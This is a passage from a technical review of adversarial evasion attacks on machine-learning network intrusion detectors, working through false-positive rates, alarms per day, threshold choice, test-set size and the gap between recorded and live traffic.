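Espindola and colleagues altered packets and extracted the features again. None of the resulting flows broke a relationship between features, as expected, because the extraction program calculates all the values from the same packets. They did not measure how many of these flows evaded the detector, so their study does not show how much of the 81% would remain with real traffic. Zaro's corrected attacks showed that impossible samples do not always exaggerate the danger.

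Impossible samples can also make a defense look better than it is. A model trained to recognize altered flows may learn only to spot byte totals that disagree. It would then catch nearly every volume edit in this experiment but none of the flows an intruder creates by padding packets, because the totals in those flows always agree. Such contradictions may explain part of the high scores of manipulated-flow detectors trained and tested only on edited feature vectors.

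### From false-positive rates to alarms per day

Suppose a network carries 10 million benign flows and 1,000 malicious ones a day. A detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate that catches 99% of the attacks raises 10,000 false alarms and 990 correct ones, so its precision is 9%. If an analyst spends a minute on each alarm, the false ones take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, every day. Grouping alarms that share a source reduces the work, but operators still have to judge each group. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

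A second detector that checks the flows the first one passed and wrongly flags 0.5% of the benign ones would add 49,950 false alarms and find at most the 10 attacks the first one missed. Precision would fall to about 1.6%, and reviewing the false alarms would take about 125 shifts.

The second detector is more useful when intruders alter their traffic. Suppose the first detector then catches only 500 of the 1,000 attacks and the second catches 400 of the rest. Detection rises from 50% to 90%, with about 125 extra false alarms for every extra attack found. An operator might accept that on a small part of the network. If the second detector checks only connections to a group of sensitive servers that receive 100,000 benign flows a day, it adds 500 false alarms a day.

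The next table applies the false-positive rates of several detectors to the same network. The rates for the botnet forests, the graph detector and the vote are estimated from the published precision and recall. The last column assumes that each detector catches every attack, so real precision would be lower.

| Detector | False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
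| Botnet forests, all features | 0.1% | 10,000 | 9.1% |
| Botnet forests, four features removed | 0.8% | 80,000 | 1.2% |
| Graph detector for Virut, hardened | 0.5% | 50,000 | 2.0% |
| Zaro's detectors, as set | 1.0% | 100,000 | 1.0% |
| Zaro's detectors, on later traffic | 1.4–1.6% | 140,000–160,000 | 0.6–0.7% |
| Vote of three networks, retrained | 1.1% | 110,000 | 0.9% |
| MANDA at its stricter setting | 5% | 500,000 | 0.2% |

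Zaro is unusual in setting one false-positive rate in advance and reporting every detection rate at that setting. Wang, Chen and colleagues do something similar for MANDA, at false-positive rates of 5% and 15%. Neither rate would be usable on a network of this size. Even detectors with nearly perfect scores can raise too many false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) presents two detectors that look for signs of manipulation in the gaps between packets, and reports that both passed at least 99% of clean traffic from connected devices. On this network, that could still mean up to 100,000 false flags a day.

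Many other studies choose the threshold that gives the best F1. Liu and colleagues did so, after training most of their detectors on equal numbers of benign and malicious flows. On evenly mixed data, a detector with precision and recall of 0.95 has a false-positive rate of 5%. Lowering that rate enough for practical use requires a stricter threshold, which makes evasion easier, so NetMasquerade would probably do at least as well against a deployed detector. Testing a defense at the same kind of threshold makes it look better than it would be in use.

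Measuring a low false-positive rate also requires a large test set. Zaro used 40,000 benign test flows per run. At a rate of 0.01%, about four would raise an alarm, but chance could easily make it two or six. Measuring that rate to within about 10% takes roughly a million benign flows. Li's test of smoothed language models included 40 normal flows, so even if none had raised an alarm, the true rate could have been as high as 7%.

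### Recorded traffic and live networks

None of the tests in the table of defenses ran on a live network. Han and colleagues came closest to checking real consequences by replaying their attacks in a simulated network. Liu and colleagues sent real packets, and their benign traffic included recordings from an internet backbone. But their attacks were replays of public datasets, and they deliberately did not target real detection systems. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024) lists the scarcity of real attack data among the main gaps in the field.

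Even within one recording, results get worse when the test traffic is later than the training traffic. When Zaro trained on the earlier flows and tested on the later ones, the convolutional network's detection of altered attacks fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, while the random forest's fell only from 99.8% to 98.5%. These recordings cover five days on a test network. Over months, an office network gains new software, devices and users, so the threshold would probably drift further.

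An operator could test a defended detector by running it on a copy of the live traffic while still relying on the existing system. A few weeks of this would show how many alarms it raises per day. The share of attacks it catches is harder to measure, because the operator does not know which live flows are malicious. Hired testers could supply known attacks, first unaltered and then altered with full knowledge of the defense.
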